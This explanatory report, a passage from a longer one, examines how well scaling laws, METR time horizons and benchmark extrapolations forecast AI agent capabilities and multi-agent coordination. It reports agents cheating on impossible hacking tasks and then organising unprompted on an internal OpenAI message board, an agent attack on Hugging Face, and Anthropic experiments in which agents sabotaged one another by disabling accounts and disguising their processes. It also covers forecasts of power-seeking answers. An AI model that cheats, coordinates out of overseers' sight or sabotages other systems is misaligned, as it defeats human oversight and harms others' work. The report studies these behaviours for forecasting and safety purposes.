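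On this account, the jumps are real for any one model, but the probability of making the jump changes gradually. A forecaster could then be right to give a new model a 30% chance of having some ability, and a second training run of the same model could turn out differently. The experiment used small, partly reset models and a modest skill, answering in the right format, so it shows that this can happen, but not that it explains the jumps in frontier models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

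### How well forecasts of benchmark scores work

Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other on whether scores on particular tasks are predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to use, or showed no trend. Small changes in method could also change the trend. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell with scale in one research group's experiments but followed a scaling law in another's, partly because the groups had offered different numbers of answer choices.

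Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better results. They ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted the formula −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy adjusted for guessing and C is the computing power used in training. They used it to predict 12 benchmark scores for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power as any model in the fit. The average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest, on mathematical word problems, was 5.6.

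The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed and excluded from the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. This is reasonable because scores near chance are noisy, but it means the formula predicts only how fast an ability will improve once it has appeared. OpenAI made the same kind of prediction across a much larger gap in computing power when it predicted GPT-4's average performance on a coding test from models trained with a thousandth as much.

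Work from 2026 supports this reading. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes simple laws that hold in controlled conditions but often fail in realistic ones. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting downstream scores as an open problem, even with well-chosen metrics. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss corresponds closely to capability across model sizes and designs, as long as the training data stays the same. This condition matters for coordination because OpenAI trained some of its models to work together, so the relation between loss and teamwork in earlier models may not have held for later ones.

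### Predicting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues tried to solve the harder problem of predicting when a better model will beat chance, using only models that perform at chance. They used finetuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Finetuning made the jump in performance appear in weaker models, and more examples made it appear in weaker models still. They measured this shift for different numbers of examples, fitted a curve to it, and extended the curve down to the few examples that a prompt would contain. They used this to predict the loss at which a model without finetuning would start to succeed.

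Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss. They could predict up to 4.3 times ahead in computing power on a broad exam and 3.9 times on mathematical word problems, but only 2.3 and 1.9 times on two language tests. If a developer used four times as much computing power each year, 4.3 times would be roughly a year's notice. Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost none of the problems in a hard programming benchmark. Snell and colleagues predicted that success would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but they could not check this forecast.

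Applying this method to coordination would require examples of agents coordinating well and a test that scores the result. Snell and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Coordination also raises a problem that their benchmarks did not, because finetuning a model on examples of teamwork would probably make it more inclined to seek out other agents, as well as better at working with them. The experiment could help show when models become able to coordinate, but it would change how inclined they are to do so, which a forecaster of unprompted coordination also needs to know.

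### From one agent to twenty thousand

Unprompted behaviour can also seem to appear suddenly because it is rare. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 tries to contact other agents without being asked. If agents act independently, the chance that at least one of n agents does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n. This is about 0.1% for 10 agents and 86% for 20,000. A developer who tested 1,000 agents before a large run would have less than a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour. The model is the same in the test and the run, so a trend in capability would not predict the difference.

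*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast such cases from small tests. A response that never appears in a test still has some probability of appearing, which can be measured for each query. This is called the elicitation probability, p. The chance of at least one bad response to n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which becomes the formula above when every p is the same. In practice a few queries are far riskier than the rest, so the forecast depends on the highest values of p.

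To estimate that end, Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of floods and other record events, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

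The method worked fairly well. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. (The match with the 86% above is a coincidence.) They also wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions for a Claude model and forecast how likely it would be to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer under the worst set. The average error was 0.05. It was larger, at 0.14, on questions where no instructions in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a forecast is most useful.

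These were multiple-choice questions, and a model's answer to one may not match what it does over days of work. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and they rely on the assumption that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. For agents working on impossible hacking tasks, a test on solvable tasks would have violated that assumption before any agent sent a message.

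### What communication does to the calculation

Once agents can communicate, they stop being independent, because one agent's message becomes part of another's input. The 86% is still a fair estimate of the chance that at least one agent tries to make contact, since no agent has influenced another before the first attempt, but it doesn't predict what happens afterward. If 20,000 agents act independently, two are expected to try to make contact, and the chance that ten or more try is about 1 in 20,000. If instead the first message leads 5% of the others to join, the group has about 1,000 members.

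Agents can also be dependent without communicating, since copies of one model given the same faulty task may all react in the same way. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of attempting contact. If they act independently, the chance that at least one attempts it is 86%. If they all always do the same thing, that chance falls to 0.01%, but if one attempts contact, they all do.

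A simple model from epidemiology shows how a small increase in each agent's chance of joining a group can make a large group appear suddenly. Let R be the average number of new agents each participant recruits, which equals the number of agents that read its messages times the chance that a reader joins. If 20 agents read each participant's messages and 4.5% of readers join, R is 0.9, and each chain of recruitment dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 agents. If 5.5% of readers join, R is 1.1, and a chain can keep growing until it runs short of new agents. If readers are picked at random, the chain has a little under a one-in-five chance of taking off. If it does, it reaches a little under a fifth of the population, or about 3,500 agents out of 20,000.

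R also depends on factors unrelated to the AI model. A message board that keeps its messages gives each one more readers, and a service that erases them stops the spread. The real incident was messier than the R model, since agents on the OpenAI board joined for different reasons and some left. But it had the same general form, since one agent's folder had attracted dozens of others within hours.

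A forecaster could have estimated some of these quantities in advance. Agents' readiness to join is the easiest to estimate because it need not be rare. A tester can leave a message from another agent where the agent under test will find it, and count how often the agent responds. If 5% of 400 agents joined in such a test, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. With 20 readers per participant, R could then be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.4, so the forecaster could not have told whether the group would stay tiny or grow into the thousands. But the forecaster would have learned that large groups were possible, which a loss curve could not have shown.

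In theory, therefore, a smooth improvement in models can produce a sudden change in what groups of them do, and people can forecast the change if they measure the right components first. For a long joint plan, the component is the reliability of each step. For unprompted contact, they are how often an agent tries to reach others and how often they respond. Someone has to think of coordination as a possibility before measuring any of these, and scaling laws don't help with that.

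## Forecasts made by extending agent benchmarks

Agent benchmarks avoid one weakness of scaling laws because they measure how well agents perform tasks, not how well a model predicts text. By 2025, several forecasters were publishing extrapolations of benchmark results. These were fairly accurate about what a single agent would be able to do, though some were too high and others too low. They were much less informative about what agents would do together.

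### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times, and it estimates the times for the rest. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits the usual S-shaped curve for success, with capability and difficulty both expressed as logarithms of human working time:

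P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here h is the agent's 50% horizon, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β is the steepness.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to a forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points determine the curve, with β at about 0.57. On that curve, GPT-5 has a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about half a minute. The curve does not show how much GPT-5's results varied among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

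The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent keeps working. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. They can also work for days on a task they will never complete, as many did in the Hugging Face attack.

METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per year. This exponential trend fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

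It was less clear which part of the trend line a forecaster should extend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had also seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, which might have led to an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but that did not happen.

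### One extrapolation, worked through

Suppose a forecaster starts with GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes in early August 2025 and extends the trend by 470 days, to November 20, 2026. If the doubling time is d days, the predicted horizon is 137 × 2^(470/d) minutes.

| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Long-run trend | 11 hours |
| 185 days | 2024 | 13 hours |
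| 135 days | 2025, up to August | 26 hours |
| 110 days | Estimates made in 2026 | 44 hours |

On November 20, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a working week. The 2025 trend would have reached 40 hours in February 2027, about three months late, and the long-run trend would not have reached it until December 2027.

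A forecaster who trusted the most recent data would therefore have done fairly well, while one who trusted the longest record would have been off by a year. It was not obvious beforehand which would do better. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis from early 2026, found that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with a score) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. According to Faisal, the doubling time was still roughly 3.6 months in November.

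One possible reason is that AI had begun to speed up its own development. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found that capabilities there had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. The investigators thought AI automation was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted, although Anthropic redacted their grounds for this. A curve fitted to earlier models could not have included this effect.

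### How much the horizons can bear

The trend is more reliable than any single point on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human task times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would shift the date at which agents reach a given horizon by more than four months.

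Equal steps along the trend also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose almost linearly. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early doublings were easy, which makes it more surprising that the later ones came faster.

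The biggest problem is the small number of very long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Anyone watching the curve for signs of trouble therefore had no reliable measurements at its top end two months before the attack on Hugging Face. METR's November update added much longer tasks.

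METR also added tasks that require judgment, with quite different results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader criticism using data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. This refutes the charts less than the title suggests, because METR had already said that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably vary by several orders of magnitude. But it means that a horizon of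 "a working week" refers to self-contained software tasks that a computer can score.

This both helps and hurts forecasts of coordination. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test with a checkable answer, which is close to what METR measures. But they showed poor judgment, spending days trying to get past a check that did not exist. A forecaster who relied only on the horizon curve would have expected them to be more effective than they were.

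### Predicting benchmark scores from release dates

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast scores on three agent benchmarks in their paper *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. SWE-Bench Verified consists of real problems to fix in open-source software, Cybench of hacking exercises, and RE-Bench of research engineering tasks in machine learning. A score of 1 on RE-Bench equals the expert baseline.

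They made each forecast in two steps. The first was a straight line from a model's release date to its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users see answers from two models and choose the better one. The second was an S-shaped curve from the rating to the benchmark score. Put together, the formula is:

score = σ(e(c × date + d) + f)

The researchers fitted c and d to the best models available at each date, and e and f to all the models. Using a general rating as an intermediate step helps because almost all leading models have one, but few have scores on any particular agent benchmark.

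The researchers tested the method on past data from 38 models and six older benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and used the earlier groups to predict the next one. The typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from the date. A different general score, calculated from results on many benchmarks, reduced the error to 8.2 points, but some leading models lack the results needed to calculate it. Using training compute instead of the date, combined with Elo ratings, gave an error of 19.7 points. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

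Pimpale and colleagues gave separate forecasts for low and high levels of elicitation, the effort put into getting the best performance out of a model. Low elicitation meant a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python tool and a file editor, and a limit of 50 messages. High elicitation meant the best publicly reported scaffolds. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best one.

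| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, low elicitation | Forecast, high elicitation | Best score reached by about then |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 81% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none given | above 1 |

The SWE-Bench result is Anthropic's November 2025 figure for Claude Opus 4.5. The same model solved 32 of the 39 Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran. These comparisons are rough because developers choose their own scaffolds and some allow more attempts.

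The forecast for the best agents was thus 6 points too high on software and 16 points too low on hacking, which is reasonable for a method with a typical error of nearly 10 points. It was least accurate on research engineering, where Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the expert baseline around December 2026, but agents passed it about a year earlier. Their 95% interval included that date, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033 and so ruled out very little. They had warned that their estimates might be too low, partly because they fitted the curves mostly to models from before developers began training models to reason at length.

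The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-Bench was about 20 points too low. By late 2025, Opus 4.5 scored about 74% with mini-SWE-agent, a public scaffold that gives a model little more than a command line. The forecasts implied a 33-point gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds, but the actual gap was about 7 points. Models had learned to do much of what scaffolds used to do for them. If organising a group followed the same pattern, agents would need less and less special software to coordinate. The agents on OpenAI's internal service were able to organise using folder names. The paper's benchmarks could not have tested whether this pattern extends to groups, because each one scores an agent working alone.

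### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, published numerical forecasts on January 14, 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon then, about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because progress might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

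By March 5 Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative. METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, only two and a half months after the release of Opus 4.5. She did not take the number literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was more impressed that the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, all of which METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Her new guess for the end of 2026 was over 100 hours.

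Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly describes agents with fairly simple scaffolds completing software projects that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. It tentatively estimates that the 50% horizon for easy-to-check tasks was a month or more as of March 1.

The November measurement of about 40 hours is at the top of Cotra's January range and less than half of her March figure. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would reach only about 52 hours by the end of December. Cotra was right to revise her forecast upward but seems to have gone too far, although an error of the size that ErnestScribbler describes could account for most of the gap. Her forecasts from the previous year had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025.

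### Expert panels and superforecasters

Panels of forecasters did worse than extrapolations from benchmark trends. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier contests. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. On this question the superforecasters' Brier score was about 0.95 and the experts' about 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

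The same people also forecast scores on three benchmarks, covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. Superforecasters had assigned probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that models reached by mid-2025, while the experts had assigned 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The four questions are not independent tests because they all concern one fast-moving technology, and people who underestimate progress on one will probably underestimate it on the others. The superforecasters' general forecasting skill did not help them on these questions, and the experts' knowledge of the field helped only somewhat.

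These panels underestimated progress even though they could look up earlier scores on each benchmark. A panel asked in 2022 about coordination among agents would have had no such scores.

### From one agent to a group

Longer horizons matter for coordination because an agent that loses track of its work after ten minutes cannot run a project for others. To complete a 20-hour task, an agent must be able to plan, keep notes and recover from mistakes. Someone who extended the curve in 2025 had good reason to expect agents to have these skills by late 2026.

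But METR designed its measure to leave out the kind of work that groups do best. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or agents could easily split them up. A team of agents that finished all thousand in an afternoon would therefore not raise the measured time horizon.

Assigned coordination arrived when agents' time horizons were still short. Anthropic described its multi-agent research system in June 2025, when the longest measured horizon was about an hour and a half. This was possible partly because searching for information splits easily into parts, so no single agent had to work for long.

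Cotra's March post makes the most direct argument linking the length of tasks agents can do to their ability to work in groups. People can't usefully divide a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on everything before it, but they can divide a month-long project and nearly always divide one that takes years. Most very long software projects may therefore be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with manager agents assigning work to others and all of them keeping good records.

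Cotra thought this would probably not work completely, because team members benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers could do without that understanding might itself take two months. But she thought it might work for a surprisingly large class of projects, because agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more record-keeping than people would.

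Cotra's forecast, published four months before the attack on Hugging Face, gives a mechanism and a rough threshold. The threshold fits events poorly on METR's general measure. Counting back from a time horizon of 40 hours in November, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, gives about 17 hours in early July, when agents on the OpenAI board were already assigning each other work. The internal model that most of them used may have been ahead of public ones, though. The threshold fits better on easily checked tasks, where Redwood Research had put the horizon at a month or more by March. In any case, it was a threshold for making steady progress on huge projects, and agents can coordinate long before they can do that.

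Cotra was also describing agents that people had set up to work as a team. The argument does not imply that agents kept apart would look for each other. The horizon data could not have shown whether they would, because METR's runs are independent and an agent under test has no partner to find. METR also looks for runs in which the agent cheated, and its reviewers can rescore them. This is the right way to measure ability, but it keeps the tendency to cheat out of the curve, and cheating on impossible tasks was what led agents to OpenAI's message board.

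Cotra's January list gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, which was its closest forecast to one about groups of agents. She imagined people setting broad goals for teams of thousands of agents, which would then run dozens of experiments on their own. This scenario involves large-scale coordination, but the forecast's test was whether a leading company's progress would slow by less than 25% if it dismissed its technical staff. Thousands of agents could therefore have coordinated without the forecast coming true. The July attack did not affect whether any forecast in the list came true.

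Cotra's post also mentions a colleague's proposal to measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large human team instead of one person. The two times are nearly the same for the tasks METR had used so far, which ranged from one second to perhaps 20 hours, but the difference grows as projects get longer. Team time would be a better measure for big projects, but it would still measure the difficulty of the task, not how well agents work together. To forecast teamwork from a trend, someone would have to give the same tasks to single agents and to groups, with the same total budget, and repeat the comparison as models improved.

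## Experiments on whether coordination improves with capability

Kim and colleagues ran a comparison close to that one. They gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams, holding the total budget fixed, and used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They released a preprint in December 2025. The *Nature Machine Intelligence* version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), has more data and makes more modest claims.

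Many people had assumed that adding agents helps, as the title of Li and colleagues' 2024 paper, *More Agents Is All You Need*, suggests. This was roughly right for tests that a model answers in one go, because several agents can outvote a mistake. There were reasons to doubt it for longer tasks. Kim and colleagues cite two studies from 2025. Cemri and colleagues catalogued 14 ways that multi-agent systems fail, which fall into three groups: poor specification of the task, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking. Gao and colleagues found that the benefit of a team shrinks as the underlying model improves. But earlier comparisons had often given teams and single agents different prompts, tools or budgets, so a team might have done better just because it had a larger budget.

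### One budget, five arrangements

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams, most of which had three working agents. Orchestrators could direct the other agents for up to five rounds, decentralised teams debated for three rounds, and an aggregator joined the independent agents' answers without comparing them. Every arrangement had the same tools and about the same number of reasoning tokens, an average of 4,800 per trial, so sending messages left fewer tokens for the task.

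The table gives average results across models for the 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. Figures for teams are changes relative to the single agent, so +80.8% means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent succeeds | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralised | +57%, independent |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralised | −35%, independent |
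| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralised | −11%, independent |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, centralised |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

Over all of these the average effect of using a team was −0.3%, or practically nothing.

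The agents' transcripts help explain the extremes. A question about a merger divides naturally among agents, with one reading the regulatory news, another reading the company's filings and a third assessing the effect on operations. A single agent doing all this in sequence ran out of budget before it got very deep. Crafting a stone wall in Minecraft takes three steps: looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, leaving a third to do the only necessary work. The team used its tokens on discussion that the task hardly needed.

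### Falling returns above 45%

Kim and colleagues found that teams stop paying off once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The figure comes from a regression, a formula that they fitted to all the results. In its two main terms for team size, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is a single agent's success on the task, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression reaches zero when P is about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45%. Below that more agents help, and above it they hurt.

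The threshold is less precise than it looks. The 95% interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below average to 0.7 above. The −0.236 coefficient is also uncertain, because the 260 results come from only six benchmarks and results on the same benchmark resemble each other. When Kim and colleagues allow for this, the coefficient's p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105, which is not significant by the usual standard. The term for single-agent success on its own remains significant. They treat this as support for the threshold, but it seems mostly to reflect that tasks which are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

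Their better evidence is a direct check on the two benchmarks that they added after the first preprint, where the threshold correctly predicted the effect of using a team for 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark (94%). These tests were small, with 20 tasks each. Kim and colleagues now call the threshold a "practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems about right. The threshold also isn't a full explanation of when teams help. Teams did badly on PlanCraft, which is above the threshold, but its steps also have to happen in order, and either fact could explain the result.

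In a January 2026 post on Google's research blog, Kim and colleagues concluded that smarter models "accelerate" the need for multi-agent systems. The experimental result might suggest that better models will make teams obsolete, but it is consistent with their conclusion if people keep giving agents harder work. A better model scores above 45% on today's tasks and no longer needs a team for them, but its users then try tasks on which it succeeds 20% of the time.

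### How a weak formula can make good choices

The regression has 20 coefficients and predicts a success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the success of a single agent, and several measures of coordination such as messages per turn. It explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among results that Kim and colleagues left out when fitting it (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler version with only ability, number of tools and number of agents reaches 0.360, so measuring how the agents coordinated improved the predictions very little. Performance rose roughly linearly with a model's ability, with no sign of acceleration among the most capable models.

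Even so, the formula chose the best of the five arrangements for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a rule using only the model's ability and an expected 20% for random choice. The formula can choose well despite inaccurate predictions because choosing requires only the right order, which an equal error across all five arrangements doesn't change. Suppose it predicts 50% for a single agent and 60% for a centralised team, and the real figures are 30% and 40%. Both predictions are wrong by 20 points, which lowers R², but the formula still correctly picks the centralised team.

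The held-out results also came from benchmarks that had already been used to fit the formula, with other models. Three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and two from Google's Gemini 3.0 series, provided a much harder test. Each scored above the range of ability that Kim and colleagues had used to fit the formula, so this was closer to real forecasting. On web research, the formula predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for all three, with 56% success. The hybrid teams got between 39% and 44%, and centralised or decentralised teams beat them each time. The formula's choice of arrangement was therefore wrong for all three models, although its predicted success rates were off by only 7.7 points on average.

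The new models also had identical scores for general ability, but a single GPT-5.2 agent succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 36% and 34% for the two Gemini models. Working in a team raised the success rate by 3 points for GPT-5.2 and by 14 points for each Gemini model. Someone could not have predicted these gains from general ability alone.

The first preprint would have given a forecaster more reason for optimism. It covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks and reported an R² of 0.513, and 0.89 when predicting a benchmark not used to fit the formula. The revised text drops the 0.89 figure and says that predicting success on an unfamiliar kind of task is difficult. The preprint's figure of 17.2 for how much independent agents amplify errors is an estimate, taken from transcripts, of the extra work that errors caused. The failure rate itself rose only from 53.4% to 63.0%, a factor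 of about 1.2.

### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

Anthropic published experiments with much larger groups on August 13, 2026. In one, 45 agents running the model Mythos Preview looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had the same instructions and its own virtual computer, and they all shared a forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or 9.9 per million tokens. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code. These found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or 3.2 per million.

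Most of this gap comes from where the agents searched and has little to do with teamwork. The independent agents had to search the core code of each project, while the group could look anywhere and found about half of its flaws outside the core. Anthropic judges that the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw when only flaws in the core are counted. I roughly calculate that the group found 4.9 of these flaws per million tokens, compared with 3.2 for the independent agents. But the independent agents found only 21 flaws, so chance alone could put their true rate anywhere from 2.0 to 4.9.

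The experiment did not include a set of agents that could search anywhere but could not communicate, so nobody can tell how much the forum contributed. Agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and the two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so the group was at least searching differently. The choice of model mattered a great deal. A group running Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

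Anthropic's second task, building an online fantasy game, was less forgiving than flaw hunting, where one agent's miss doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic tested five models, giving groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours and a shared code repository. To change the shared code, an agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that is then merged into the main version or abandoned. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them because the changes kept conflicting.

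Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but the typical agent had kept almost entirely to its own files, so there was little to conflict over. A forecaster tracking merged work would have inferred steady progress in coordination during a period when the agents had mostly stopped working together. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5, the newest, both merged most of its changes and shared much of its code.

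The games were all bad. Anthropic also tried assigning roles and, in another version, appointing one agent chief executive, but neither made much difference.

### Secrets, liars and turf wars

Some of Anthropic's tests measured whether agents can combine what they know. In a "hidden profile" task, four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all share favour the wrong option, and the facts that show which one is right are scattered among them. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance.

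Anthropic says that performance on this task "scales with model intelligence", but the gap between Mythos 5 and the other models matters most for forecasting. With 400 trials per model, the gap is far too large to be noise. A line through the weaker models' scores would not have predicted Mythos 5's 85%. The test may have a built-in threshold, because a group votes for the right candidate only once someone's private fact carries enough weight to change the majority.

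The ability to spot an unreliable partner improved more gradually. An agent made decisions using reports from four scouts, without being warned that any of them might lie. One scout lied at a set rate, but the reports overlapped, so the agent could catch contradictions by comparing them. Newer models did better, and the models ranked in the same order in four scenarios. When the unreliable scout lied most often, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its routing decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

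The experiment most relevant to unprompted coordination required three agents to rewrite one program in three different languages. Each agent started out unaware of the others. All of the models soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them and turned to sabotage. Agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival programs, and disguised their own programs as a competitor's. One agent running Opus 4.8 later wrote in an apology that it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", a hidden background program.

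How these fights ended depended heavily on the model. In 98% of 120 runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours. However, Mythos agents often locked the others out before making peace, so better models seem to have been better at both. If the runs had been judged right after the lockout, they would have counted as evidence that capability makes agents treat each other worse.

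### Being able to help and choosing to

Studies from other laboratories show why plotting "coordination" as a single curve would be misleading. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. Two agents each saw a copy of the maze with about half the squares hidden, and they had to agree on every move. A model given both copies of the maze could usually make good progress alone, but nearly every model did worse when it had to work with another instance of itself. In one failure, one agent gave positions as row then column and its partner read them as column then row, so they disagreed about where the walls were.

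Larger models and those trained to reason at length generally did better in pairs, with exceptions such as Grok 3, which did worse than Grok 3 mini. OpenAI's o3 opened by proposing a system of coordinates, giving its starting position and asking for the squares it couldn't see. GPT-4.1 mini, which could also solve mazes alone, explained little more than the symbols. When Davidson and colleagues paired the two models, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did, where 1 means reaching the goal.

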